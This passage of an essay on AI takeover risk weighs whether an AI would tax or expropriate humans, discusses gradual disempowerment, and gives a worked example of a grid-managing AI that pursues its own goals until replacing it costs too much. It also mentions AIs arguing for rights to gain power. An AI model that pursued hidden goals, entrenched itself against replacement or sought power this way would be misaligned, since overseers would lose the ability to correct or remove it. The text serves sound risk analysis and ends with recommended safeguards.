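The reassurance depends on people being useful. Thompson argues that they would be, because the AI would have better things to do than mine zinc. But suppose machines could use the same land and energy to bring in 40 a year once people were out of the way. Then *s* would be 40, more than the 30 the AI could collect in tax, so taking everything would bring in more every year, however patient the AI was. Moreover, in every version where people can't punish the AI, it has already won. A taxed population might escape what Bales calls incapacitation and still suffer domination, with no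 say in how civilisation develops.

### Handing over power without a fight

All four premises describe a contest, but people might give AI control without one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and companies depend on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, those who run the institutions have less reason to care what people want.

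In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of that paper writes that humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this may be more likely than not.

People can delegate a decision without losing power. Bales, citing the philosopher Amy Allen, gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Delegation becomes a loss of power if people can't take that power back. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI but be unable to manage without it.

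Thompson's condition for punishing theft shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI that manages a country's electricity does harm worth 10 each year by favouring its own goals. Replacing it in the first year would cost 2, so people would replace it if they noticed the harm. If they don't notice, and the cost doubles every two years as engineers retire and older equipment disappears, replacing it will cost more than 10 in less than five years. After that, anyone who compares the cost of replacement with a single year's harm will keep the AI. The harm over many years may be far greater than that cost, but nobody ever has to decide whether to surrender.

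Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be more careful than this. They argue that an AI has to perform well in less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones, and that laws and the fear of expensive failures will slow this progression. Grace adds that people distrust systems whose values they can't check, and may prefer human staff with AI tools wherever trust matters. These are good reasons to expect that people won't hand power to an AI that often fails. They apply less to an AI that performs well for years, because its good performance would lead people to give it more power.

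Corporations are a partial precedent. Grace observes that much of the case against AI would apply to them too, since they pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can. They cause problems, but people have mostly kept them under control. She accepts that this may be because corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A company run by AI systems would lack that restraint unless someone built in a substitute.

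Some people might also hand over power out of sympathy. Grace imagines AIs that own no property and have no vote but argue movingly that they are an oppressed minority. Whether they were right would matter a great deal morally, and people might find it very hard to tell.

People's resolve would make no difference in any of these cases, because they would see no opponent to resist. Independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work by hand, and regular practice in switching over would limit the disruption caused by withdrawal, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend. These measures would have to be in place early. Workers have often forced governments and employers to give way by striking, but if machines already did all the work, a strike would not harm the AI.
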